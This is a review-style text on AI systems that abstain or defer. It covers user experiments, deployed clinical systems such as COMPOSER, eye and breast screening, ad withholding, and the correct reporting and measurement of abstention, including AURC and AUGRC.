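### Wrong advice compared with none

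Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023), in *Know What Not To Know*, asked 108 lay people to decide whether short phrases described a laptop or a jacket that someone wanted to buy. Twenty phrases were clear and ten were ambiguous, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand". A simulated assistant gave everyone correct suggestions for the clear phrases. For the ambiguous phrases, it gave one group correct suggestions, another group wrong suggestions and a third group none.

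Accuracy on the ambiguous phrases was 76% with correct suggestions, 69% with none and 42% with wrong ones. Compared with no suggestions, wrong ones lowered accuracy by 27 points. Correct ones raised it by only 7 points, and that gain was not statistically significant. If we take these figures at face value, a system should show suggestions for such phrases only if more than 79% of them are right (27/(27 + 7)).

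In the group that received wrong suggestions, 56% of participants said the suggestions had not influenced them. People's own reports are therefore a poor guide to whether they can ignore bad advice. The stakes were low, though, and each group received either all correct or all wrong suggestions on the ambiguous phrases, whereas a real system would give some of each.

### What to tell people when the system defers

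Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, varied the message that comes with a deferred case. They recruited 198 lay people online to look for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Each person judged 80 images on which an AI model had deferred, 20 with each of four messages:

| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
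| That the model had deferred | 61.9% |
| That it had deferred, and its prediction | about 59% |
| Neither | 58.4% |
| Its prediction only | about 57% |

In the averages reported by Bondi and colleagues, people were most accurate when they were told that the model had deferred but not what it had predicted. Their accuracy was about 3.5 percentage points higher than with no message, or less than one extra correct answer in 20 images.

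Predictions did harm because people followed the wrong ones. Compared with no message, seeing only a prediction lowered accuracy by 8.7 points when the prediction was wrong and raised it by only 5.1 points when it was right. The model tended to make mistakes on images that people also found difficult, which made those mistakes hard for people to correct.

The researchers chose the images so that exactly half of the predictions were wrong. At the rates above, showing predictions would neither help nor harm overall if 63% of them were right. Across all the deferred images in the test data, 57.7% were right, so showing them would probably still have done slight harm in ordinary use.

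Bondi and colleagues suspect that the word "deferred" made people concentrate harder, but they didn't time the answers. Two experts on the Serengeti images also did better when they knew that the model had deferred. All 80 images were deferred cases, so the experiment didn't test how people treat the advice a system gives when it doesn't defer.

### Clinicians who know that a prediction is missing

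In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested how withholding an AI model's advice affected 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians read about real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination of them. The model made a separate prediction for each disease, so it could withhold one prediction about a patient and show the other two.

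Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For those six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction and 134 to see a version that replaced suspect predictions with the message "the model defers to you". The researchers used the known diagnoses to pick 28 of the 135 predictions as suspect, and about 90% of these were wrong, so they identified errors better than a real system could.

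| | No AI | All predictions shown | Suspect predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Suspect predictions* | | | |
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| *Other predictions* | | | |
| Treatment accuracy | 76% | 81% | 83% |

Withholding the suspect predictions brought unneeded treatments back to the level without AI, but did not reduce missed treatments. When patients had the disease, clinicians who saw a wrong prediction of "unlikely" missed 41% of the needed treatments, and those who saw the deferral message missed 42%. The rates were similar even though the clinicians had confirmed beforehand that a deferral is not evidence about whether the patient has the disease.

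Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may still have read the deferral as the absence of a diagnosis. Alternatively, the diseases with visible predictions may have come to mind more easily.

This is direct evidence that an AI's silence can have the same effect as reassurance, but it has two weaknesses. First, the preregistered main outcome was diagnosis, not treatment. Diagnostic accuracy recovered almost completely, and the rise in missed diagnoses from 39% to 46% was not statistically significant. Second, clinicians always saw the patients without AI first, so only the comparison between the two AI groups is fully randomised, and those groups missed needed treatments equally often. The increase in missed treatments compared with the first three patients could partly reflect the order. A general drift towards treating less seems unlikely, however, because clinicians in the deferral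 group missed slightly fewer needed treatments when they saw predictions (11%) than without AI (15%).

Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice, but by 2 points among those who had. Experience with these tools may therefore help, although the clinicians who had used them were also older and more likely to be physicians.

Overall treatment accuracy, weighted by the number of predictions of each of the two kinds, was about 73% without AI, 75% when clinicians saw every prediction and 77% when the suspect ones were withheld. If the clinicians had treated the withheld diseases as accurately as they did without AI, the last figure would have been about 79%. Selective advice still gave the highest average accuracy, but a hospital might not want it if a missed treatment does much more harm than an unneeded one. The clinicians were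 also answering a survey for a $50 gift card rather than treating patients.

### Advice that the system is unsure about

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients with and without an AI's estimated probabilities. Measured against the average opinion of five specialists, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their average accuracy. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out.

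Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a shadow on the image raises both the radiologist's estimate and the AI's to 30%. If the AI's estimate adds no information to hers, the chance is still 30%. If she counts it in full as new evidence, she arrives at 62%.

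These results favour withholding uncertain predictions, but the experiment didn't test that directly. The radiologists saw either all of the AI's predictions for a patient or none, so they were never told that the AI had deferred. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the best design would leave most cases to the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI advice. Their calculation assumes that radiologists would decide after a deferral as they did without AI, an assumption that partly failed for Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians.

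Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested such a division of work, though with lay people. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, with help from GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment took place in 2024. The preregistered plan, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), called for 2,000 participants to each judge eight statements under every design.

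In two of the five designs, GPT-4o's answer was final when it was confident, and people judged the remaining cases. People were about equally accurate whether or not they saw GPT-4o's uncertain estimates. When people made every decision, hiding all of GPT-4o's estimates made them significantly less accurate. Showing each estimate as one of three levels worked about as well as showing it in full.

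Uncertain advice did harm in the Serengeti and X-ray experiments but made little difference in the fact-checking experiment. The fact-checkers saw a calibrated probability instead of a flat prediction such as "no animal present", which may have made them more careful. This can't be the whole explanation, because the radiologists also saw probabilities.

### Time and effort

Radiologists in the X-ray experiment took about 4% longer with AI advice, or roughly seven seconds on an average reading of 2.8 minutes. But *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which AI assistance cut reading time by 27%. Neither figure measures reading time when a system withholds only some of its advice.

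In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, the median clinician finished the whole survey in 20 minutes with selective advice and 19 minutes with all the advice. These times are too coarse to show whether clinicians spent longer on the diseases for which the AI withheld advice. Clinicians rated the patients with suspect predictions as slightly harder when the AI deferred (1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4) than when it showed everything (1.20) or when they had no AI (1.17).

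The fact-checkers spent less time on a statement when GPT-4o was confident and more when it was uncertain. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that the reduced effort only slightly affected the quality of people's own judgements, so the confident estimates were still worth showing.

Deferral can also save time because people review fewer cases. Bondi and colleagues estimate that their system would cut a month's review of camera images from 302 hours to at most three. They appear to have calculated the 302 hours at ten seconds per image, although they also say that easy images take one second. Reviewing every image at that speed would take about 33 hours, so the saving would be roughly tenfold instead of a hundredfold.

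### Trust in the advice that remains

People in Papenmeier and colleagues' experiment rated the assistant about as capable when it abstained as when it made suggestions. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated the abstaining version 5.58 for competence and 5.72 for trustworthiness, compared with 5.75 and 5.78 for the version with correct suggestions and 5.75 and 5.88 for the version with wrong ones. None of the differences was statistically significant, but with about 36 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect. The ratings also show that people didn't notice the wrong suggestions.

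*In Automation We Trust* (2020) found that people trusted a system less when it asked them about the cases it was unsure of. They rated their trust in it at 3.98, compared with 4.50 for a system that asked about random cases and 4.87 for one that asked about cases where it was confident. They also considered it more deceptive than the system that asked about confident cases. These results may differ from those of Papenmeier and colleagues because their assistant gave correct advice on two thirds of the phrases, so users often saw it succeed between abstentions.

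None of these experiments directly tested whether people follow wrong advice more readily once they know that a system withholds its doubtful cases, and ratings don't show this either. Papenmeier and colleagues' abstaining assistant gave no wrong advice. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, 91% of the remaining predictions were right. Clinicians were slightly more accurate on these when the AI withheld its suspect predictions (83%, compared with 81%). They may have trusted the remaining advice more, but the difference is small enough to be chance. Because so few of those predictions were wrong, extra trust would mostly have helped.

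The radiologists and fact-checkers, by contrast, gave too little weight to the AI on average. When GPT-4o was confident, the fact-checkers would have done better by simply accepting its answer. But they also saw its uncertain estimates, and people might respond differently to a system that shows only confident advice. Researchers could test this by putting the same wrong recommendations into a system that abstains and one that never does, then comparing how often people follow them.

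## Trials and observations of systems in use

The clinicians and radiologists in these experiments judged past cases, so no patient waited or travelled because a system had abstained. In a working clinic, an abstention can mean another photograph, another appointment or no action. Studies of deployed systems can measure these consequences, but they rarely separate the effect of abstaining from the effects of other changes that came with the system.

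### Sepsis warnings

COMPOSER, a hospital warning system for sepsis, estimates each emergency patient's risk every hour from vital signs, laboratory results and medical history. Before it gives a score, it compares the patient's data with stored examples from patients with sepsis and from patients without it. If the data fit neither set closely enough, COMPOSER marks that hour as "indeterminate". The check uses conformal methods and is mainly a test for unfamiliar cases, though missing or mistyped data can also produce an "indeterminate" result.

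*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) reports how often the algorithm, COMPOSER, abstained on recorded data from two US medical centres. In emergency departments, it abstained on 14–16% of the time windows from patients without sepsis and 7–10% of those from patients with it. In intensive care, the rates were 25–28% and 12–14%.

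Because the sepsis warning system tries again every hour, an abstention usually delays a warning instead of preventing it. In the median cohort, only 1.1% of patients with sepsis had every time window around onset marked indeterminate. An hourly abstention rate can therefore make such a system look much less useful than it is over a whole hospital stay.

Shashikumar and colleagues credit the indeterminate label with cutting false alarms by 77–85% compared with simpler models, but COMPOSER also handles missing data differently from those models, so the label may not explain all of the reduction. The size of the gain also depends on the measure. In intensive care at the second medical centre, false alarms per patient-hour fell from 0.296 to 0.043, but the share of alarms that were correct rose only from 23.0% to 24.3%. Both models were set to detect 80% of sepsis cases, so the two measures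 must count alarms differently.

#### The hospital study

Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues studied COMPOSER, a sepsis prediction model, in two emergency departments in San Diego (*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, 2024). When a nurse opened the chart of a high-risk patient, an alert gave the main reasons for the patient's risk score. The nurse could notify a doctor, record that treatment was already under way, or record that no infection was suspected.

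The study compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before the launch of COMPOSER with 1,152 from the 145 days after it. Mortality after the launch was 9.5%. A statistical model that adjusted for factors such as season, age and severity of illness predicted 11.4% without COMPOSER. The difference of 1.9 percentage points corresponds to about 22 fewer deaths.

More than half of that difference comes from the model's prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. Mortality before the launch was 10.3%, and the observed fall was only 0.8 points, or about nine fewer deaths among 1,152 patients. The prediction may well be right, since the period after the launch ran from December to April and sepsis outcomes are worse in winter. But the predicted range was 9.8% to 13.0%, and the observed rate was only just below it. Mortality fell significantly at one hospital and did not change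 significantly at the other.

The number of alerts is another reason for caution. Nurses received about 235 a month, or roughly 1,120 over the period. In earlier tests at the same sensitivity, about 20% of COMPOSER's alerts in emergency departments were correct. If that rate held in use, the alerts reached about 225 patients with sepsis. Saving 22 of them would require cutting their mortality by almost 10 percentage points, when the expected mortality for all patients with sepsis was only 11.4%. Either the alerts were much more accurate in use, or they reached patients at unusually high risk, or something else contributed to the fall in mortality. Boussina and colleagues suggest that the launch may have made staff more attentive to sepsis.

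The definition of sepsis could also have affected the result. Patients counted as having sepsis only if they had a blood culture, at least four days of intravenous antibiotics, and signs of organ damage. If the alerts led doctors to test and treat milder infections, more mild cases would count as sepsis, and mortality would fall even if no lives were saved. The number of sepsis patients rose from 7.2 to 7.9 a day, but that could be a winter effect, and the median severity of illness was the same in both periods.

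#### What abstaining contributed

Even if COMPOSER caused the whole improvement, the study doesn't show whether the indeterminate label contributed. The hospitals introduced the score, the alert, a chat link to doctors and staff training at the same time, and no group of nurses used a version that scored every patient. The article reports neither the live system's indeterminate rate nor what happened to the patients it marked indeterminate.

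The label may have helped by keeping alerts rare. Nurses received an average of 1.65 alerts a month each and closed only 5.9% of them without a response. Patients received antibiotics about 7 hours sooner when nurses said they would notify a doctor than when nurses recorded no suspected infection. This supports the idea that alerts sped up treatment, although nurses probably called doctors about the patients who looked sickest, whom doctors would have treated quickly anyway.

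When the system abstains, the patient gets ordinary care without an alert. Since alerts appear only for high scores, a nurse presumably sees no alert for either an indeterminate patient or a low-risk one. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how staff should treat the two groups differently. They suggest sorting indeterminate cases by cause so that, for example, a patient with too little data could get more laboratory tests. The distinction matters because Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians missed as many needed treatments when an AI abstained as when it wrongly reassured them.

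### Eye screening

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness. Several AI systems look for this damage in photographs of the eye and abstain when a photograph is too poor to judge. Their abstention rates vary widely:

| Setting | System | Abstention rate | Measured on |
|---|---|---|---|
| US trial | IDx-DR | 3.9% | Patients, after repeat photographs and dilation |
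| Thai clinics | Google's system | Over 20% | Photographs |
| Indian clinics and hospitals | Google's ARDA | 20.9% | One sampled photograph per patient |
| German diabetes centre | IDx-DR | 25.5% | Patients, without dilation |

*Dilation* means widening the pupils with eye drops, which makes it easier to photograph the retina.

#### The 4% in the trial

IDx-DR was the first diagnostic AI that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised to work without a clinician checking its result. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested it in ten primary care offices. The system abstained on 33 of the 852 patients who had a reference diagnosis from specialists.

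Staff worked hard to keep the abstention rate low. Only 65% of patients completed the photographs at the first attempt. The rest needed up to five retries, and the total came to about 90 retries for every 100 patients. Almost a quarter of patients needed their pupils dilated. The abstention rate doesn't include this work, which took patients' and staff time even when the system eventually gave a result.

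The trial also shows that the fallback affects how many cases screening catches. Ten of the 33 patients without a result had disease that needed a specialist's attention. Among the patients who got a result, the system found 173 of 198 such cases, or 87%. If the 33 are sent to a specialist, screening catches 183 of 208 cases, or 88%, but adds 23 unnecessary referrals. If they go home, it catches 83%. The reported sensitivity of 87% excludes these patients, so it doesn't measure either outcome.

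#### When the fallback is worse than the old system

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched nurses use Google's system in 11 Thai clinics and interviewed them about it. Before the AI arrived, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a remote specialist. Patients typically waited one to two weeks for a result, according to the paper, though *MIT Technology Review* puts the wait at up to ten weeks. The AI could give a result in under ten minutes.

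*MIT Technology Review* reported in *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) that the system rejected more than a fifth of the eye photographs. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. A patient whose photograph was rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or paid time off. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing photographs, and were frustrated when they thought the eyes looked healthy and the trip was unnecessary.

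Patients whose photographs the software couldn't read were in one respect worse off than before. The new system sent them to a specialist in person, even though a human might have been able to read the photograph. Under the old system, a specialist would have looked at it remotely, and many of these patients would never have had to travel.

*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that the researchers responded by having eye specialists review the rejected photographs together with the patient's medical records, instead of having the clinics refer every such patient automatically. This avoided unnecessary travel and missed work without changing the AI's threshold.

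Some of the delay came from uploading photographs over slow internet connections rather than from abstention, and one nurse said that her clinic could screen only ten patients in the first two hours of the day. An evaluation that compared only total waiting times would not separate this delay from the delay caused by rejected photographs.

A larger Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients from 2018 to 2020, with specialists checking every photograph as a safeguard. Clinics referred 31.5% of the patients, but this figure combines referrals for disease, poor photographs and weak eyesight, so it doesn't isolate those caused by abstention.

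#### Who gets no result

Systems abstain more often for some patients than for others. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a sample of 4,537 photographs from ARDA, which had by then screened more than 600,000 people. ARDA couldn't grade 32.5% of photographs from people over 60, compared with 14.9% from younger people. One likely reason is clouding of the lens, which becomes more common with age.

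Human specialists found 13.1% of the photographs ungradable, compared with ARDA's 20.9%. They could therefore grade at least 351 (37%) of the 947 that ARDA rejected. The developers had set a strict standard for photographs to keep ARDA's diagnoses accurate, and Brant and colleagues note that each hospital could choose its own standard.

The strict standard did catch some serious disease, because patients with an ungradable photograph were referred to a specialist. ARDA's reported sensitivity of 97.0%, with four severe cases graded too low, implies that it graded about 134 of the 146 severe cases. The other 12 or so were apparently in photographs it rejected. All 146 patients met the conditions for referral, so the headline finding that no severe case was missed depends partly on the rule of referring patients with ungradable photographs.

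Abstentions had a larger effect at a German diabetes centre that didn't dilate patients' pupils. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) compared IDx-DR with specialists' examinations of 1,716 patients. The system rejected the photographs of 438 patients, and another 133 had missing or incomplete photographs, so a third of the patients got no result.

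Among the patients it assessed, IDx-DR found 90% of those with more than mild disease, but it found only 53% of all such patients at the centre. By these figures, about 130 of the 571 patients without a result (23%) had more than mild disease, compared with 183 of the 1,145 with a result (16%). In the US trial, the rate was 30% among the 33 rejected patients and 24% among the rest, though 33 patients are too few to be sure of a difference. If this pattern is general, it would be a serious mistake to assume that a patient without a result is probably healthy.

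A clinic that refers everyone without a result avoids that mistake but creates more work. Poschkamp and colleagues calculate that, under this policy, IDx-DR would refer 900 of the 1,716 patients. The policy would miss only two cases of severe disease and would still save specialists almost half of their examinations. But 571 of the 900 referrals, nearly two thirds, would be for patients without a result.

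#### Giving a result anyway

The German researchers also ran the photographs through a second system, RetCAD, which warns about poor photographs but still scores them. At the manufacturer's threshold, RetCAD would have referred only 369 patients but missed 13 severe cases. At a lower threshold, which the researchers chose in order to send more patients to specialists, it would have referred 766 and missed two.

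The adjusted system would miss as many severe cases as IDx-DR with 134 fewer referrals. This suggests that a score from a poor photograph can be more useful than no score, as long as the clinic acts on even slight signs of disease. But the comparison favours RetCAD, because the researchers chose its threshold using the same patients they tested it on. The two systems also differ in many ways besides how they handle poor photographs.

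Accepting nearly every image is also risky. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* describes an AI system that accepted 99.5% of eyes at a public health centre in India. Human graders found 50 of the 686 eyes ungradable, but the AI flagged only about four of those. Twenty-one of the 50 had cataracts. A patient with a cataract could therefore receive an all-clear based on a photograph in which a specialist couldn't see the retina properly.

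Many quality checks instead reject photographs that specialists could grade. A camera tested in *Performance of a Retinal Imaging Camera With On-Device Intelligence for Primary Care* prompted staff to retake 50 photographs. Specialists could grade 30 of those, and all but one of the 293 it accepted. An unnecessary retake is a minor inconvenience while the patient is still in the chair, so a camera can use a stricter check than a system that responds to a poor photograph by sending the patient to another town.

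*Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a review of systems in practice, found rates of ungradable images from 3% to 24%. In one study, the AI rejected 36% of images, while an ophthalmologist rejected 16%.

Researchers know much less about what patients do after an abstention. According to *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, patients are more likely to attend a follow-up appointment after AI screening. But the studies behind that finding lacked data on ungradable images, so they can't show how many patients without a result dropped out. The German calculation assumes that all 571 referred patients will attend. If only half did, about 65 of the 130 with disease would remain undiagnosed, assuming patients with and without disease were equally likely to attend.

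### Breast screening

In Germany, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), added an AI that labelled scans only when it was confident. It marked some scans as normal and alerted radiologists to others that looked suspicious, to reduce missed cancers. It gave no prediction on the rest, and radiologists read those without its help. The AI labelled a little over half of the scans normal and between 1% and 2% suspicious, so it abstained on roughly 40%.

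The study covered 463,094 women at 12 screening sites, and 260,739 of them had their scans read with AI support. *Application of ultrasound in combination with other methods in gynecological disease*, a review that summarises the results, gives a detection rate of 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, 17.6% higher than without it. The rate without AI was therefore about 5.7, which means about 260 extra cancers were detected in the AI group. Radiologists also called back a smaller share of women in that group for further tests.

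Radiologists in PRAIM decided when to use AI, and women were not assigned to it at random. The scans read with and without AI may therefore have differed in ways that a statistical adjustment can't fully correct.

PRAIM also can't show what the undecided category contributed, because it compared the AI with no AI rather than with a version that labelled every scan. The AI gave radiologists no direct help with unlabelled scans, so the extra cancers were probably found mostly through the suspicious labels. The normal labels may also have helped, if they let radiologists spend more time on difficult scans. Abstaining may have prevented some errors by keeping weak predictions away from radiologists, as the X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues suggests.

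*Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of AI-Assisted Mammography and the Systemic Immune-Inflammation Index* summarises interim results from MASAI, a randomised trial of AI in breast screening, in which one radiologist with AI found 20% more cancers than two radiologists without it. Random assignment makes MASAI stronger evidence than PRAIM that AI support increases detection. But the trial changed both the number of readers and the information they had, and it didn't test whether the AI should withhold uncertain predictions.

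#### Workload and thresholds at new sites

The same review reports that AI reduces radiologists' reading time by 17–91%. That range is too wide for a hospital to predict how much time its own radiologists would save.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's mammography AI in Britain's National Health Service. Researchers simulated replacing the second of two readers with the AI and estimated that this would cut reading time by 32%. The estimate is based on recorded scans, and a busy clinic might not save as much.

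The researchers then ran the AI at 12 sites on 9,266 cases without letting it affect anyone's care. The new scans differed enough from the earlier ones that the thresholds needed resetting.

If a system like PRAIM's scored all scans slightly higher at a new hospital, fewer would fall below the cut-off for "normal", and radiologists would have more to read without help. If it scored them lower, it would label more scans normal, including some with cancer. Lower scores would be harder to notice because the system would appear to be saving more time. A trial run in which the system's output isn't used in care lets a hospital find the problem before it affects patients.

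### Advertisements not shown

Researchers have studied a commercial version of the same choice for much longer. In *To Swing or Not to Swing* (2008), Broder and colleagues asked when a site should show no advertisement because none available suits the page or search. They tried a simple relevance threshold and a classifier applied to all the candidate advertisements together. Both did well when tested against more than 28,000 judgements by human editors, but such judgements can't show whether people would behave differently after seeing fewer poor advertisements.

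*Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes Google's experiments with live users on "ads blindness", the habit of ignoring advertisements after seeing too many bad ones. Google randomly assigned users to different treatments, such as more or fewer advertisements, for a long period, then showed all the groups the same advertisements. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from what users had learned during the experiment.

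People who had seen better advertisements became more likely to click on later ones, so an ordinary short test can give the wrong answer. It counts the revenue lost from withheld advertisements but ends before users change their habits. Google used the findings to halve the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages.

If a site withholds its least relevant advertisements and immediately loses 5% of its revenue, it breaks even if users later click on the remaining advertisements about 5.3% more often (1/0.95 = 1.053), assuming each click earns the same amount. A two-week test would show only the initial loss.

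The length of the test also mattered in a later experiment on the music service Pandora. Pandora randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to different numbers of advertisements for 21 months (Huang, Reiley and Riabov, *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, 2018). People who heard more advertisements listened less, and the effect was about three times as large as a one-month test would have shown.

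These experiments mostly changed how many advertisements people saw, not how a site chose which ones to withhold. Google found that ad quality affects later clicks, which suggests that choosing well matters, but the Pandora result is only about quantity. Medical systems may also have delayed effects, since staff who see fewer false alarms may take later alarms more seriously. COMPOSER's five months in use were too short to show whether nurses would keep responding.

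### What the studies randomised

| System | Random assignment | What is known about abstained cases | Tested the abstention rule separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER | None | No separate outcomes from live use | No |
| Eye screening | None in these studies | Disease rates in the US trial and German centre, but not whether patients attended follow-up | No |
| Breast screening | AI support as a whole, in MASAI | Radiologists read PRAIM's unlabelled scans | No |
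| Advertising | Number or quality of advertisements | Later clicks or listening by the same users | Partly |

Advertisers have come closest to testing an abstention rule because they can change what millions of people see at little risk. A hospital could run a similar test by using the same model for everyone and randomizing only what happens when it abstains. With COMPOSER, half of the nurses could see nothing when a patient's result is indeterminate, as they presumably do now, and the other half could see a message that the system cannot assess the patient and that more laboratory tests may help.

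Such a trial would be unlikely to detect an effect on deaths. If 1.1% of patients with sepsis never receive a usable score around its onset, that is about 13 of the 1,152 patients treated after COMPOSER's launch, and perhaps one or two of them would be expected to die. Even if the message prevented every one of those deaths, the effect would be impossible to distinguish from chance. The time from an indeterminate result to the next laboratory test would be a more practical outcome, because indeterminate hours are common and the message should affect that time directly.

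## How to report abstention alongside outcome gains

In the thousand-case example, a company could truthfully report that abstention cut the error rate from 20% to 5%, even though no recommendation improved. The system originally made 200 bad recommendations in 1,000 cases. With abstention, it makes 35 in the remaining 700, the same 35 it made in those cases before. The rate fell only because the company stopped counting the other 300 cases.

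A full account gives the final outcome of all 1,000 cases. The physician in this table, as in the cost theory, is right on 90% of the cases she receives.

| | Recommends on all | Abstains on 300, then nothing happens | Abstains on 300, then a physician decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good actions | 800 | 665 | 935 |
| Bad actions | 200 | 35 | 65 |
| No action | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| Physician reviews | 0 | 0 | 300 |

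By abstaining, the system avoids 165 bad actions and gives up 135 good ones. If the physician reviews those 300 cases, she makes 270 good decisions and 30 bad ones, so the final error rate is 6.5%. The claim that the error rate fell from "20% to 5%" is equally true whether or not she takes over.

### Different cases and convenient thresholds

Comparing two abstaining systems is harder because they may answer different cases, as the interview-screening methods did. Suppose A and B each answer 700 of 1,000 cases. A makes 35 errors and B makes 49, so A has the lower selective risk, 5% against 7%. But on the 600 cases that both answer, A makes 33 errors and B makes only 18. B's disadvantage comes entirely from the 100 cases it answered and A abstained on, where B made 31 errors. B may well have better predictions but a worse confidence score. If so, the remedy is to replace the score rather than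 the model.

A team can also get a low selective risk by picking the threshold or the confidence score after seeing the results. Suppose a system is wrong on 20 of 100 test cases, and the team withholds 30 cases using a random confidence score. On average, 14 errors remain among the 70 answers, which is still 20%. If the team tries twenty such scores and publishes the best, it can expect only 10 or 11 errors, or about 15%, but the expected error rate on new cases is still 20%.

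### Counting the gain over every case

The outcome gain per case received is

c × g₁ + (1 − c) × g₀ − k

where c is coverage, g₁ is the average improvement over the comparison on cases where the system recommends, g₀ is the average change on cases where it abstains, and k is the added cost of review and delay, averaged over all cases. If g₀ already includes the physician's time, k should leave it out.

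The result depends heavily on the comparison. The next table gives totals for 1,000 cases, using the values from the theory section, where a good action scores 1, a bad one scores −4 and each physician review subtracts 0.3.

| Compared with | Change on the 700 | Change on the 300 | Change from review costs | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same system recommending on every case | 0 | +675 | −90 | 585 |
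| A physician deciding every case, right on 90% of both kinds | +175 | 0 | +210 | 385 |
| A physician deciding every case, right on 95% of the 700 and 78% of the 300 | 0 | 0 | +210 | 210 |

The last row is the most realistic of the three if the cases that are hard for the system are also hard for people. In that row, the system's advice on the 700 cases is exactly as good as the physician's own decisions, so the whole gain is her saved time, which a hospital might still want. The row also assumes that she decides the 300 withheld cases as well as she did without the system, but the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment didn't entirely manage that.

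### Why abstained cases stay in the denominator

Researchers running a randomised drug trial normally compare everyone assigned to the drug with everyone assigned to the alternative, including patients who never took their pills. They call this an *intention-to-treat* analysis. People who stop taking a drug are often sicker than those who continue, so leaving them out of one group makes the groups less comparable.

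Excluding the patients on whom a system abstained can make an ineffective system look beneficial. Suppose researchers assign 1,000 patients to care with an AI system and 1,000 to care without it, and the system has no effect on anyone. In each group, 700 patients have clear cases and a 4% rate of bad outcomes, while the other 300 have difficult cases and a 24% rate. Each group therefore has 100 bad outcomes, or 10%. If the system abstains on the 300 difficult cases in its group and the researchers exclude those patients, they will report a rate of 4% with the system and 10% without it, which looks like a 60% reduction in bad outcomes.

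Researchers can study the answered cases alone if they also run the system silently in the comparison group. They can then compare the patients it answered in one group with the patients it would have answered in the other. In this example, both figures would be 4%.

Tests without a comparison group can mislead in a similar way. For example, the US eye-screening trial calculated its sensitivity figure using only patients who received a result.

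### Curves and the areas under them

Developers often want one number for how well a system abstains across all thresholds. They start with the risk-coverage curve, drawn by sorting cases from most to least confident and accepting them one at a time. The table does this for two systems, A and B, that each get two of five cases wrong. A is wrong on its third and fourth most confident cases, and B is wrong on its most and least confident cases.

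| Cases accepted | Selective risk, A | Selective risk, B | Bad-action rate, A | Bad-action rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| 2 | 0% | 50% | 0% | 20% |
| 3 | 33% | 33% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 50% | 25% | 40% | 20% |
| 5 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Average | 24.7% | 49.7% | 20% | 24% |

*ShiftGuard* (2026) calculates the *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC) as the average selective risk. Lower is better, and B's AURC is twice A's.

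Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that AURC penalizes confident errors far too heavily. An error on the most confident case adds 1 to the error rate when one case is accepted, 1/2 when two are accepted and 1/3 when three are. Under the weights derived in *UtilityBench* (2026), an error on the most confident of 1,000 cases adds about 11 times as much to AURC as an error on the 500th.

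Traub and colleagues instead propose averaging the bad-action rate, which they call the generalized risk. This average is the *area under the generalized risk-coverage curve* (AUGRC). Under this measure, an error on the most confident of 1,000 cases counts only twice as much as one on the 500th, and B scores only slightly worse than A.

A random ordering would average 40% on AURC and 24% on AUGRC. B's AUGRC is also 24%, which is fair because B ranks a right answer above a wrong one in exactly half of the possible pairs. But its AURC of 49.7% makes it look much worse than random.

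For a large test set, Traub and colleagues give the formula

AUGRC = (1 − q) × a × (1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2

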